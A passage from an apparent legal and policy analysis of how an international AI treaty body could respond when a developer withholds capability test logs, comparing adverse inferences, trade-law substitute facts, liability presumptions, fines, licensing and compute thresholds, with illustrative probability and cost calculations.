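Daley suggests designing inspections to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and to let the inspected side check what inspectors collected and kept. Daley considers it still conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state.

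These arguments would justify refusing to hand over weights or training methods, and perhaps refusing continuous monitoring. They are much weaker grounds for refusing a single test. Suppose the body offers to let Firm A's own staff run a sealed test on the firm's premises, under supervision, with only "above" or "below" the threshold disclosed. The firm might still worry that rivals would learn from the result how far ahead it is. It could reasonably ask the body not to publish a result below the threshold, but it could not ask to keep the result from the body, because that is the one fact the treaty entitles the body to know.

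## Presumptions, substitute facts and penalties as alternatives

If Firm A refuses even that sealed test, the international body could draw an adverse inference, but it would have to guess why the firm refused. Lawmakers in other fields have found ways to avoid guessing. Some let officials replace the missing evidence with other information, or tell courts what to presume. Others fine the company for its silence, or forbid an activity until the company proves the activity safe. We can compare these tools with an adverse inference by asking what triggers each one, what it establishes, whether it is meant to find the truth, and how the company can rebut it.

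### Facts available in trade investigations

Governments held the missing evidence in the WTO disputes over aircraft loans, wheat gluten and rice, but in an anti-dumping investigation a private company usually holds it, as in Firm A's case. A company dumps a product when it sells the product abroad for less than it charges at home. The importing country may add a duty of up to the difference, but its officials need the company's sales records to calculate that difference, and they cannot search an office in another country.

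Article 6.8 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement lets officials investigating dumping use the "facts available" if a company fails to provide necessary information within a reasonable period or significantly impedes the investigation. Article 12.7 of the WTO's subsidies agreement has almost the same wording for investigations of foreign subsidies. Article 12.7 does not mention adverse inferences, though Annex V of the same agreement does. Officials only have to show that the company did not supply information they need, not that it is hiding something.

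Annex II of the Anti-Dumping Agreement gives the company some protection. Officials must warn it that they will use other facts if it does not answer. They must take account of what it does provide, and they cannot reject an incomplete answer if the company did its best. They must also treat second-hand information "with special circumspection", checking it against independent sources where practicable. If Firm A handed over its March scores but withheld the logs, a body bound by these rules could question the scores but not simply ignore them.

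In *Mexico – Definitive Anti-Dumping Measures on Beef and Rice* (2005), the WTO Appellate Body examined a law that required Mexican officials to use the highest margin they could obtain from the facts available. Suppose a rice exporter charges $450 a tonne abroad and won't reveal its home price. Trade statistics suggest a home price of $500, which gives a margin of about 11 per cent of the export price. A competitor's invoices suggest $630, which gives a margin of 40 per cent. The law would have required officials to use 40 per cent even if they trusted the statistics more. It also applied to exporters who had never received a questionnaire.

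The Appellate Body found that the law violated both agreements. Officials may use other facts only to fill gaps in the evidence and reach an accurate result, so those facts must generally "reasonably replace the information that an interested party failed to provide". In anti-dumping cases, officials must also compare the evidence and choose the best.

India later challenged American officials' use of the highest available subsidy rates against companies that had not cooperated. In *US – Carbon Steel (India)* (2014), both governments agreed that officials may not choose unfavourable facts to punish a company, but they disagreed about how carefully officials must compare the evidence. India wanted a comparison in every case. The WTO Appellate Body thought this too rigid because there may be only one reliable source. It expected officials to explain their choice and to make some comparison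 when they have several facts to choose from.

A refusal still matters under this approach. The Appellate Body said officials may consider how the information came to be missing, including whether the company knew the consequences and whether officials offered adequate protection for its confidential information. Firm A's fear of leaks would be relevant, but officials cannot base a decision on such circumstances alone. *US-Carbon Steel (India) (DS436), and US-CVD (China) (DS437)* (Ramanujan, 2015) concludes that a company's failure to cooperate can help explain why officials chose a particular fact but cannot be the sole ground for choosing it. Ramanujan, who was a lawyer for one of the parties, also notes that the Appellate Body did not apply its standard to the facts, so officials had no example of a sufficient explanation.

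In a dispute about Canadian paper, American officials used hardly any substitute facts. Their questionnaire asked companies to report any "other forms of assistance" from a government. If officials later found unreported assistance in a company's accounts, they applied what they called "adverse facts available" and concluded that the assistance was a subsidy they could offset with a duty. In one investigation of Chinese solar cells, the assistance was a tax deduction for wages paid to disabled workers. Officials can offset a subsidy only if it is specific to certain companies or industries, but they did not try to find out whether the deduction was.

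The WTO's appeal report in *United States – Countervailing Measures on Supercalendered Paper from Canada* (2020) condemned this practice because officials had not checked whether the missing information was necessary and had decided that the assistance was a subsidy without regard to any facts on the record. One of the three appeal judges would have dropped the issue because the United States had already revoked the duties, but did not defend the practice.

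The body could make the same mistake with Firm A. Suppose it asks for a list of every capability test the firm has run, and inspectors later find one missing from the list. The omission may breach the firm's duty to answer, but it does not show that the model crossed the threshold, because the test might have measured something harmless.

A reasonable substitute is harder to find for a capability score than for a price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is a score of 80 on an agreed test. Firm A's last public model scored 70, and each of its recent models improved on the one before by about 7 points, so the body's best estimate for the new model is 77. Another developer once gained 15 points in one step, and the same gain would put Firm A's model at 85. A rule like Mexico's would require the body to use 85. The Appellate Body's approach would let it use 85 only if it had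 a reason to think Firm A had made a similar jump. If the former engineer remembered a score of about 82, Firm A's refusal could help explain why the body relied on the engineer's memory rather than the trend.

An estimate of 77 would also remove the firm's reason to cooperate. If the true score is 84, Firm A avoids a halt by saying nothing. If it is 74, the firm gains nothing by opening its files, because the body already treats the model as below the threshold. With an estimate of 82, an innocent firm would have to produce its records to avoid a halt. Annex II warns companies that they may get a less favourable result if they don't cooperate, but a result based on honest estimates will sometimes be more favourable than the truth.

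### Presuming that a product is defective

Legislators can put pressure on a company more directly by requiring courts to treat a fact as proved when the company withholds evidence. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) does this for products including software and AI. Under Article 9, an injured person with a plausible claim can ask a court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can take steps to protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

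The presumption covers only the defect. The claimant must still prove the injury and, in most cases, that the defect caused it. Article 10 also helps claimants when a company has disclosed its evidence but its product is so complex that proving the case is excessively difficult. If the claimant then shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. A similar rule might help the body if Firm A produced thousands of ambiguous logs, but it would give the firm less reason to cooperate, since producing the logs would not protect it from a presumption.

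Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and that it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. In January, Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* found fragmented progress across France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* adds that many member states were not making progress and that the published drafts already differed meaningfully. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a state has made it national law, so claimants in slower states may not be able to use the presumption at first.

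The European Commission also proposed a rule closer to Firm A's situation. Article 3(5) of its draft AI Liability Directive covered defendants who disobeyed a court order to disclose or preserve evidence about certain AI systems. The court would have presumed the breach of duty that the claimant wanted the evidence to prove, unless the defendant showed otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the draft because it foresaw no agreement.

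That draft avoided a common difficulty with adverse inferences, which is that nobody knows exactly what a missing document would have shown. If the treaty copied Article 3(5), the body could order Firm A to produce the March logs to establish whether the model can do most of a laboratory's research. If the firm disobeyed, the body would have to presume that the model can. The firm would therefore know in advance which conclusion it had to disprove. The body would have to word the purpose of each order carefully, because that purpose would determine the presumption.

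### Presuming that a work was in the training data

Writers and artists often cannot find out whether a developer trained a model on their work. The TRAIN Act, a bill reintroduced in the US Congress by Senator Peter Welch in 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena training records if they believed in good faith that a developer had used their work. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

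French senators have proposed a presumption that does not depend on a refusal to disclose evidence. According to the Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA*, the bill followed national talks in which copyright owners and AI providers failed to agree on a solution. The version in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) applies to civil disputes, including those already in court. A judge would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work once some indication from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. If a chatbot recited two pages of a novel, the provider might have to answer the novelist's claim even if the novelist had seen no training files.

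The bill is not yet law. *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), an editorial in a French legal weekly, reports that the Senate adopted it unanimously on 8 April. A committee of the National Assembly approved the same text by early June. Burnod (2026) reports in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* that the committee voted for a compromise amendment on 18 November. But the full Assembly ran out of time to examine the bill the next day, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026). The European Parliament has also proposed a presumption of use, but it generally has to ask the Commission to introduce EU legislation.

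Industry has strongly opposed the bill. Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026) reports that the French developer Mistral and the trade body AFNUM were still fighting it in November. Journal du Net's commentary *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) objects that the bill would demand an impossible proof of a negative, multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI companies. Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, reports that companies warned that some models might leave France but did not say which.

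The legal weekly's editorial replies that secrecy about training data already deprives authors of an effective remedy and leaves their property rights with little substance. On this view, the presumption places the burden on the side that can meet it. That is a good answer to a developer with a complete list of its training data, who can search it for a particular novel. It is less convincing if the developer kept no such list. A model might also have learned parts of a famous novel from reviews and quotations, so even an honest developer could have trouble explaining why its chatbot reproduced them.

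Firm A would find it harder to prove that its model lacks an ability than a copyright defendant does to prove that a book was not used in training. The defendant can search a finite list of training files and establish that the book is not on it, but a low test score cannot rule out an ability as firmly. A treaty that presumed a crossing would therefore have to specify how much testing is enough to rebut the presumption. Otherwise the firm might produce all its records and still lose.

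*Amendement N° AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have stopped French judges from presuming use if the provider had met its transparency duties under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act. It was meant to make French and European law consistent, but the committee rejected it. Article 53 requires only a summary of a model's training data, which would often not show whether the developer used a particular book. An AI treaty could have the same problem if it exempted any developer that filed a general report. An exemption for developers that passed a supervised capability test would make more sense, because the test addresses the disputed fact.

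The trigger also determines how often a presumption is wrong. In the earlier example of 100 firms, 66 refused to produce records and 48 of those were innocent. If refusal alone triggered the presumption, it would initially be wrong about 73 per cent of the firms it covered. If the body also needed independent evidence that was five times as likely for a firm over the threshold as for one under it, the error rate would fall to about 35 per cent. Many of the innocent firms would then come forward to rebut the presumption, which is much of its purpose. The remaining errors would mostly involve firms that could not prove their innocence or whose secrets were worth more to them than the training run.

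### Fines for refusing to answer

A fine punishes a developer for withholding evidence without deciding the disputed fact, so it avoids the debate among arbitration scholars over whether an adverse inference is a punishment. The EU's AI Act relies on fines for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 91 of the Act, the European Commission can ask a developer for its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers can answer on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they say.

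Article 92 also lets the Commission test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the information request as the first of three escalating powers, and explains that a developer can be fined under Article 101 for not responding to a request. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any developer with a turnover above €500 million.

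In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over manipulated sexual images made with X's AI tool, Grok. This was the Commission's best-known action against an AI tool that year, but Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) points out that it was brought under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act. By December the AI Act's powers over general-purpose models were only four months old, too new to show whether the threat of a fine makes a developer disclose its files.

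A fine of that size might not be enough to make Firm A cooperate. If the firm's turnover is $20 billion, a 3 per cent fine is $600 million. In the earlier example, cooperating would cost an innocent Firm A $2 billion in exposed secrets, so it would rather pay the fine. A firm over the threshold that expected to lose $10 billion from a halt would also rather pay, and would get to continue training. In either case, the body would collect $600 million without learning whether the firm was over the threshold.

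Protected access would make the same fine much more effective. If it reduced the cost of exposed secrets to $100 million, an innocent firm would cooperate rather than pay the $600 million fine. A firm over the threshold would still refuse, because cooperating would lead to a halt that cost it $10 billion. Refusal would then be strong evidence that a firm had crossed the threshold, even though the fine was not meant to prove anything. Doubling the fine without protected access would not have this effect, because $1.2 billion is still less than the secrets are worth. The treaty could instead impose a daily penalty until the firm answered. This would eventually cost an innocent firm more than its secrets are worth, but the body might wait a long time for the answer.

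A fine has another advantage over an inference, because it falls on the firm that refused and not on State A. But State A would have to pass a law allowing someone to fine Firm A, and it might not enforce that law against a company it considered strategically important. To contest the fine, Firm A would have to show that it had answered the request, or that the body had no right to make it. Evidence that the model was safe would not be a defence.

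### Requiring the developer to prove its case

The treaty could avoid the need for an adverse inference by prohibiting a training run until the developer proves that the model will stay below the threshold. Drug companies already work under this kind of rule. If a company does not give the US Food and Drug Administration enough trial data, the agency does not approve the drug, and it does not need to decide whether the missing data would have shown that the drug was harmful.

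A developer could make its argument in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed explanation of why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases from operators of offshore oil installations since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. If Firm A needed a safety case for its training run and left out the test results, it would not get permission. The licensing body could refuse a licence without deciding that the model was dangerous, and Firm A could get the decision reversed by supplying better evidence.

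This works less well at the start of a training run than for a finished drug, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The developer would have to rely on forecasts from smaller models. The treaty could grant permission in stages and require a new test at each one, but then a developer might find out halfway through a very expensive run that it could not continue.

The number of innocent developers refused a licence would depend heavily on the quality of the tests. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have models over the threshold, as before, and the body grants a licence only if the chance that a model is over the threshold is below 5 per cent. A good test clears 90 per cent of the models under the threshold and 10 per cent of those over it. It therefore clears 74 models, of which 2, or about 2.7 per cent, are over the threshold. The developers of all 74 get a licence, and 8 innocent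 developers are refused one. A worse test still clears 90 per cent of the models under the threshold but also clears 30 per cent of those over it. It therefore clears 78 models, of which 6, or about 7.7 per cent, are over the threshold. That is above the 5 per cent limit, so the body refuses a licence to all 100 developers, including the 80 innocent ones.

If the body's investigators had the burden of proof instead, all 78 developers that passed the worse test could continue, including the 6 with models over the threshold. Choosing between the two rules therefore partly means choosing who should suffer from the poor state of capability testing. Putting the burden on developers would give them a reason to pay for better tests, but also a reason to design tests that their models pass, so the body would need its own experts to choose or repeat the important ones.

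Delay would be expensive too. If Firm A rented 100,000 chips for $2 an hour each and they sat idle during a 60-day review, the delay would cost $288 million. A large developer could use the chips for other work or absorb the loss more easily than a small one. Officials might also be slow to approve anything, since the public would blame them for a disaster but would rarely notice a useful model that came out a year late. If the inspectors came from competing states, Firm A would have reason to worry that they might ask for more tests just to hold it back.

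A licensing rule would not deal with a developer that trained in secret. The body would first have to prove that an unlicensed run had taken place, and if the developer refused to say how it had used its chips, the body would again have to decide what to infer. Many states might also refuse to join a treaty that required their companies to get foreign approval before starting a run. Reversing the burden is easier to justify for a few very large runs than for all AI development.

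### Using computation as the trigger

To know which runs are large enough, the body needs a fact it can establish without the developer's secrets. The EU's AI Act uses the amount of computation. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so belongs to the Act's category of models with systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The data centre in the earlier example would pass that figure in about 28 hours at full speed.

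The developer must notify the Commission, and under Article 52 it can argue that its model exceptionally does not present systemic risks. If the Commission rejects this argument, the developer has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, but it doesn't have to stop training. A rough presumption is tolerable in the AI Act partly because the developer of a harmless model loses some time and money but keeps its project.

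An AI treaty could use the same trigger to decide who must provide evidence, and keep the capability threshold for deciding who must stop. Once chip records and electricity use showed that Firm A's run was likely to exceed 10^25 operations, the firm would need a licence to continue. The treaty might require a supervised test whenever the total doubled, so Firm A would face six tests between 10^25 operations and the example's maximum of 8.6 × 10^26. The body could tell when each test was due without the firm's cooperation, but would need that cooperation to run it. If Firm A refused a test, its licence would lapse, whatever its reasons.

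The threshold would need frequent revision. If it stayed at 10^25 while developers built larger models, the body would have to review many that were far from dangerous. Better algorithms could also let the most worrying run fall below the threshold and escape review. The Commission can amend the AI Act's figure as technology changes, and a treaty body would need a similar power. A developer near the threshold might dispute how to count computation spent on generating training data or on failed runs, so the treaty would have to define carefully what the total includes.

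### The tools applied to Firm A

If Firm A withheld its March test logs, the body's options would differ as follows.

| Tool | What triggers it | What it establishes | Does it aim at the truth? | How Firm A can rebut it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse inference | An unexcused refusal, with some independent evidence | The logs would have hurt the firm | Yes | A good reason for refusing, or other evidence about the model |
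| Facts available | Necessary information is missing | An estimated score, based on other records | Yes | The logs, or evidence for a better estimate |
| Rebuttable presumption | A disobeyed order, or a plausible sign of a crossing | The model is over the threshold unless the firm disproves it | Partly, since it also puts pressure on the firm to answer | Proof that the model is below the threshold |
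| Fine | Failure to answer a lawful request | The firm broke its duty to answer | Not about the model | Proof that it answered, or that the request was unlawful |
| Burden on the developer | A planned run above a set amount of computation | The firm may not train yet | Only when the firm produces evidence | Proof that the model is, or will stay, below the threshold |

*Each row assumes that the treaty expressly provides for the tool and that State A has given it effect in national law.*

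## From a developer's refusal to a finding that the threshold was crossed

If the treaty relies on an adverse inference, the body's investigators have to get from Firm A's silence to a statement about its model. Written out in full, their argument has seven premises:

1. The treaty gave the body the power to ask for the March test logs.
2. The logs exist, and Firm A has them.
3. The body offered adequate protected access.
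4. Firm A gave no satisfactory explanation for refusing.
5. The body warned Firm A what it might infer.
6. Other evidence also suggests that the model is over the threshold.
7. The logs would have settled the question.

The investigators conclude that the logs show a crossing, so the body should make a threshold finding.

The whole argument may be unsafe even if each premise looks safe. If the body were 90 per cent sure of each of the seven premises, and they were independent, it would be only 48 per cent sure that all of them were true. A false premise sometimes defeats the argument, but more often it means that innocent firms have another reason to refuse, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

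### Testing the premises

Firm A's lawyers might argue that the treaty covers finished models but not records of tests run during training. An innocent firm that believed this would refuse too, because handing over one set of logs makes it harder to withhold the next. The body could reply, as the WTO's Appellate Body told Canada, that a party cannot judge its own dispute. An even fairer process would have a separate panel rule on the objection within a week, and would count the refusal against the firm only if it continued after the ruling.

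The firm might instead say that it never ran the March test, or that a contractor ran it and kept the logs. Nobody can prove that a file does not exist, but the body can look for traces of one, such as a contractor's invoice or computing time that staff booked for the test. If the contractor has the logs, the body should check whether the contract entitles Firm A to a copy.

When the body decides that its protected access was adequate, it is judging its own security, and Firm A would suffer the loss if the body was wrong. One check is whether other developers accepted the same terms. If nine out of ten had let inspectors use the same kind of reading room, the tenth should be able to explain how its files differ. It might have a good reason to refuse if its secrets are unusually valuable.

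Firm A could also fail the test for a satisfactory explanation because it cannot give its explanation in full. For example, its logs might describe work for State A's army, and even saying so might break the law. The firm could tell a neutral expert, who would report only whether the reason was genuine. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would remove the excuse of commercial secrecy. In its scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. A developer would then have little basis for refusing an inspection to protect its methods, because they would already be public.

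A warning about the inference gives a dishonest firm time to edit its logs. The body can reduce this risk by requiring the firm to register hashes of its files before it learns what the investigators suspect. The body should warn Firm A as well as State A, because a private company is not a party to the treaty and might otherwise have no right to reply.

The other evidence may be weaker than it looks because of how the investigators came to suspect Firm A. Suppose the body monitors 80 innocent developers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking suspicious by accident. The body should then expect four false alarms, and Firm A might be one of them. The investigators should therefore look for evidence that was not part of the original suspicion, including evidence in the firm's favour. For example, if the new model could do most of a laboratory's research, the firm would probably be using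 it that way, so still hiring hundreds of researchers for the same work would suggest that the model can't do it.

### What "unfavourable" leaves open

Suppose all these objections fail, and the body properly infers that the March logs would have hurt Firm A. The logs could still have hurt the firm without showing that its model crossed the threshold. They might show that staff skipped a safety review the company had publicly promised, or that the model scored 78 when the threshold was 80. They might also show a score of 83 on a test whose answers had leaked into the training data, in which case nobody could say what the model would have scored on a fair test.

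These possibilities matter even if the body is certain that the logs are unfavourable. In the example of 100 firms, suppose that all 20 firms over the threshold have unfavourable logs, and that half of the 80 firms under it do too, because of broken policies, near misses and ambiguous tests. Then 60 firms have unfavourable logs, but only 20 of them have crossed the threshold. Even a correct adverse inference about a firm's logs would therefore leave a 33 per cent chance that the firm had crossed the threshold.

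A narrower request would help a great deal. Suppose the body asks only for the model's highest score on an agreed test in March. The skipped safety review is then irrelevant, and perhaps only 4 of the 80 innocent firms have a score that would embarrass them. Of the 24 firms with an unfavourable answer, 20 would have crossed the threshold, or 83 per cent. If the body asks only whether any score reached 80, a firm that scored 78 gives the same answer as one that scored 40, so a near miss would not embarrass it either.

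Investigators who don't know which file contains the answer could ask for an index first, and then for the one or two records that matter. If they instead request 10,000 files and Firm A refuses, nobody can tell which of them it wanted to hide.

The threshold also has to be precise. Suppose the treaty prohibits models that can do "most" of a laboratory's research "without human help", and the logs contain an engineer's remark that the model can basically do the team's job. The remark would count against Firm A, but lawyers could argue for months about whether it showed that the model had crossed the threshold. If the treaty instead prohibits a score of 80 on a named test, in any of five runs with no human input, the logs either contain such a score or they don't. But the score is only a proxy for the danger, and developers may train their models to score just below 80.

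Even when a limit is numerical, people can disagree about whether it was crossed. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. During the 1980s the American government said that some Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit, but it had to estimate the size of each explosion from distant seismic readings. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the readings were consistent with Soviet compliance.

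### What draft treaties say about refusals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cites that test limit as a precedent in two draft AI treaties. MIRI is a US nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless development stops. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency governed by a wider group of states. Many articles in the two drafts are nearly identical.

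Both drafts would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. Firm A's data centre in the earlier example would pass the upper limit in less than three hours. The body could therefore stop the run on evidence about the chips, without assessing what the model can do. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that its drafters would prefer a limit on capability, but that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training.

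The drafts do deal with missing information, but mostly by stopping an activity and not by drawing a conclusion about it.

| Article | What the body does not get | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Enough access to the data for a supervised run | The body may refuse permission for the run |
| VII | Assurance that chips are not doing prohibited work | The operator must switch the chips off |
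| X | Access to a suspected site within 24 hours | None |
| XI | An acknowledgement of another state's concern within 36 hours and a clarification within 5 days | None automatically, but the concerned state can go to the Executive Council |

*The same rules appear in both of MIRI's drafts.*

Under Article IV, the body may deny a run because it has not seen the data, whatever the data contain. The reversed burdens discussed earlier work the same way. Article VII applies this approach to hardware, so a data centre that inspectors cannot understand must shut down even if it is doing harmless work such as weather forecasting.

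Article X of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers challenge inspections but does not specify what happens if the host State refuses to admit inspectors. An inspection requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities" and a vote of the Executive Council. The host State must then open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Inspectors must protect sensitive information and pass on only what is relevant to the treaty. If the host State refuses access, the other states could treat the refusal as a violation under Article XI, and the Council could then require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. But no article allows the treaty body to infer from a refusal that a model has crossed a threshold.

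The closest provision is a definition in Article II of both drafts. If a developer trains without authorisation and beyond the limits in Article IV, the body must assume that the aim is superintelligence. Refusing to share evidence does not trigger this presumption about purpose, but it might lead to a training run that does. Suppose Firm A withholds its data, the body denies permission for a supervised run, and the firm trains anyway. If the limits in Article IV include the need for permission, the body would have to assume that Firm A was trying to build superintelligence, even though nobody had seen the withheld data.

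Under Article XII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a state with "credible evidence" of prohibited AI activities may respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. It should normally try sanctions and the UN Security Council first, and its action must be necessary and proportionate. But the article does not define credible evidence. Given the experience of Iraq, it should state that a developer's refusal alone does not qualify.

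Other proposals give less detail on this point or use thresholds that are harder to measure. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft, commits states to sharing monitoring information "in good faith" and testing emergency plans for halting a training run at the moratorium threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review, describes a proposal by Cass-Beggs and others that would prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate controls exist. A refusal would be especially hard to interpret under that rule, because two honest experts could read the same logs and disagree about whether the risk was acceptable.

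### Whose refusal it is

MIRI's drafts oblige states, not developers, to open suspected sites. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that Article I also forbids states from letting anyone within their jurisdiction work towards superintelligence. State A could therefore break the treaty through Firm A's actions, but whether it has done so depends on the law of state responsibility.

The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001, and courts often cite them. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The conduct of its ministries, police and courts is attributable to it. A private company's conduct usually isn't, unless the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or the state later adopts the conduct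 as its own.

The International Court of Justice applied similar principles after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. It found that the initial attack was not Iran's act, though Iran had breached its duty to protect the embassy. The occupation became an act of the state once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities had approved it and decided to continue it. Likewise, State A would probably become responsible for Firm A's silence if it announced that the logs would stay secret as a matter of national policy, but just expressing sympathy for the firm would not be enough.

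A state can also breach its own duty by doing too little about a private company, which lawyers call a failure of due diligence. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state sponsoring a company to mine the ocean floor must do its utmost, through laws and enforcement, to make the company comply. It added that the state does not guarantee compliance and that riskier activities require greater diligence. The comparison with AI is fairly close, since the seabed rules also involve a private operator, a responsible state and an international authority.

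If State A ordered Firm A to stay silent, the order is State A's own act. A domestic secrecy law would not excuse it, because a state cannot rely on its internal law to justify breaking a treaty. If State A could have seized the logs but did nothing, it probably failed to exercise due diligence, because it could not claim ignorance after the body's written request. If State A fined the firm, obtained a court order and searched its offices without success, it probably did enough. But if State A's court had blocked the search to protect trade secrets, the obstruction would be attributable to State A.

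State A's responsibility for a refusal does not reliably indicate what the refusal proves. An adverse inference depends on the motives of someone who knows what the logs contain. If State A told all its developers to refuse every foreign request, they would obey whether or not their models had crossed the threshold, so Firm A's refusal would prove nothing about its model. A firm's refusal would be much more suspicious if it persisted despite fines and a court order, even though State A had done nothing wrong.

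| What State A did | Is it responsible for the silence? | Refusal rate over and under the threshold | Probability of a crossing after the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered all developers to refuse | Yes | 100% and 100% | 20% |
| Could have compelled Firm A but did nothing | Probably | 90% and 60% | 27% |
| Fined Firm A and obtained a court order, but the firm defied both | Probably not | 60% and 5% | 75% |

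*Illustrative rates, with a prior of 20 per cent.*

The order to refuse would be stronger evidence that the threshold was crossed if State A had issued it only to Firm A, a week after officials read the March results. The body would then be basing its inference on what those officials knew.

The body should therefore decide separately whether the model is over the threshold and whether State A broke the treaty. If it finds that the model is over the threshold, State A has to stop the training run even if it did its best to get the logs, but State A can be sanctioned only if it broke the treaty itself. If State A obstructed the inquiry but the evidence about the model is weak, the body can find that State A breached its duty to cooperate without ruling on the threshold.

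### How sure the body must be

Whether to halt a training run depends on the cost of each mistake as well as on the probability of a crossing. Let p be that probability, C_false the cost of halting a model that is under the threshold, and C_miss the cost of letting one that is over it continue. A halt has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. A halt is better when its expected cost is lower, which is when:

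p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a mistaken halt does 3 units of harm and a missed crossing does 7, a finding requires a probability of 3/10, or 30 per cent. The earlier figure of 27 per cent for an ordinary refusal is just below that level, while the 69 per cent for a refusal of protected access is well above it.

A short pause should need less evidence than a halt. If a mistaken pause does 1 unit of harm and a missed crossing still does 7, a pause is justified once the probability of a crossing exceeds 1/8, or 12.5 per cent. The body's starting estimate was 20 per cent, so it could have paused the run before asking Firm A for anything, and the refusal adds nothing to the case for a pause. A body that cited the refusal as its reason would misrepresent why it acted. It would also have to explain why it did not pause every other developer with a 20 per cent chance of a crossing, including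 those that cooperated.

That calculation overstates the case for a pause because it assumes that a short pause prevents all the harm of a missed crossing. If it did, nobody would ever choose the more burdensome halt, but training resumes when the pause ends. If the pause prevents only 3 of the 7 units of harm, the probability needed to justify it rises to 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. The prior of 20 per cent is then too low, but an ordinary refusal raises it to 27 per cent, which is just enough. Whether a refusal matters can therefore depend on what the body expects to accomplish during the pause.

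The rule gives little guidance if one kind of error would do enormous harm. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. If a missed crossing does 2,997 units of harm and a mistaken halt still does 3, the rule requires only a 0.1 per cent probability that the threshold was crossed. Almost any frontier developer would exceed that probability, whether or not it had refused to disclose anything. Someone who accepts those figures has little use for adverse inferences and good reason to prefer a general ban on large training runs.

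A mistaken halt can also do harm beyond stopping one company's project. State A might leave the treaty in protest, and other states might follow. If that possibility raises the harm of a mistaken halt from 3 to 10 units, the bar rises to 10/17, or 59 per cent. The body should count this harm, but carefully, because State A could then protect its developers by threatening to leave.

The cost rule also has a different purpose from the standard of proof, since it guides whether to halt a run rather than whether to find that the model crossed the threshold. With a bar of 30 per cent, the body might sensibly halt a run when it was 35 per cent sure of a crossing. But it should not announce that the model had crossed the threshold, because it would still think the model was probably under it. It could call its decision a precautionary halt and keep the term "threshold finding" for cases that meet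 the treaty's standard of proof.

### Inspection, pause or halt

The body can usually do something between ignoring a refusal and ending the project. Suppose an inspection costs an innocent firm 0.3 units and detects four out of five crossings in time to prevent the harm. Suppose also that a short pause costs an innocent firm 1 unit and prevents 3 of the 7 units of harm, as before. The expected costs are then:

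| Response | Before any refusal (20%) | After an ordinary refusal (27%) | After a refusal of protected access (69%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.4 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Inspect | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Pause | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Halt | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

*Illustrative costs. The percentages are the probability that the model is over the threshold.*

An inspection is by far the best response to an ordinary refusal. If the developer refuses protected access, a halt is slightly better than an inspection, though a more reliable inspection would be better than a halt. An inspection that detected nine out of ten crossings would have an expected loss of about 0.6.

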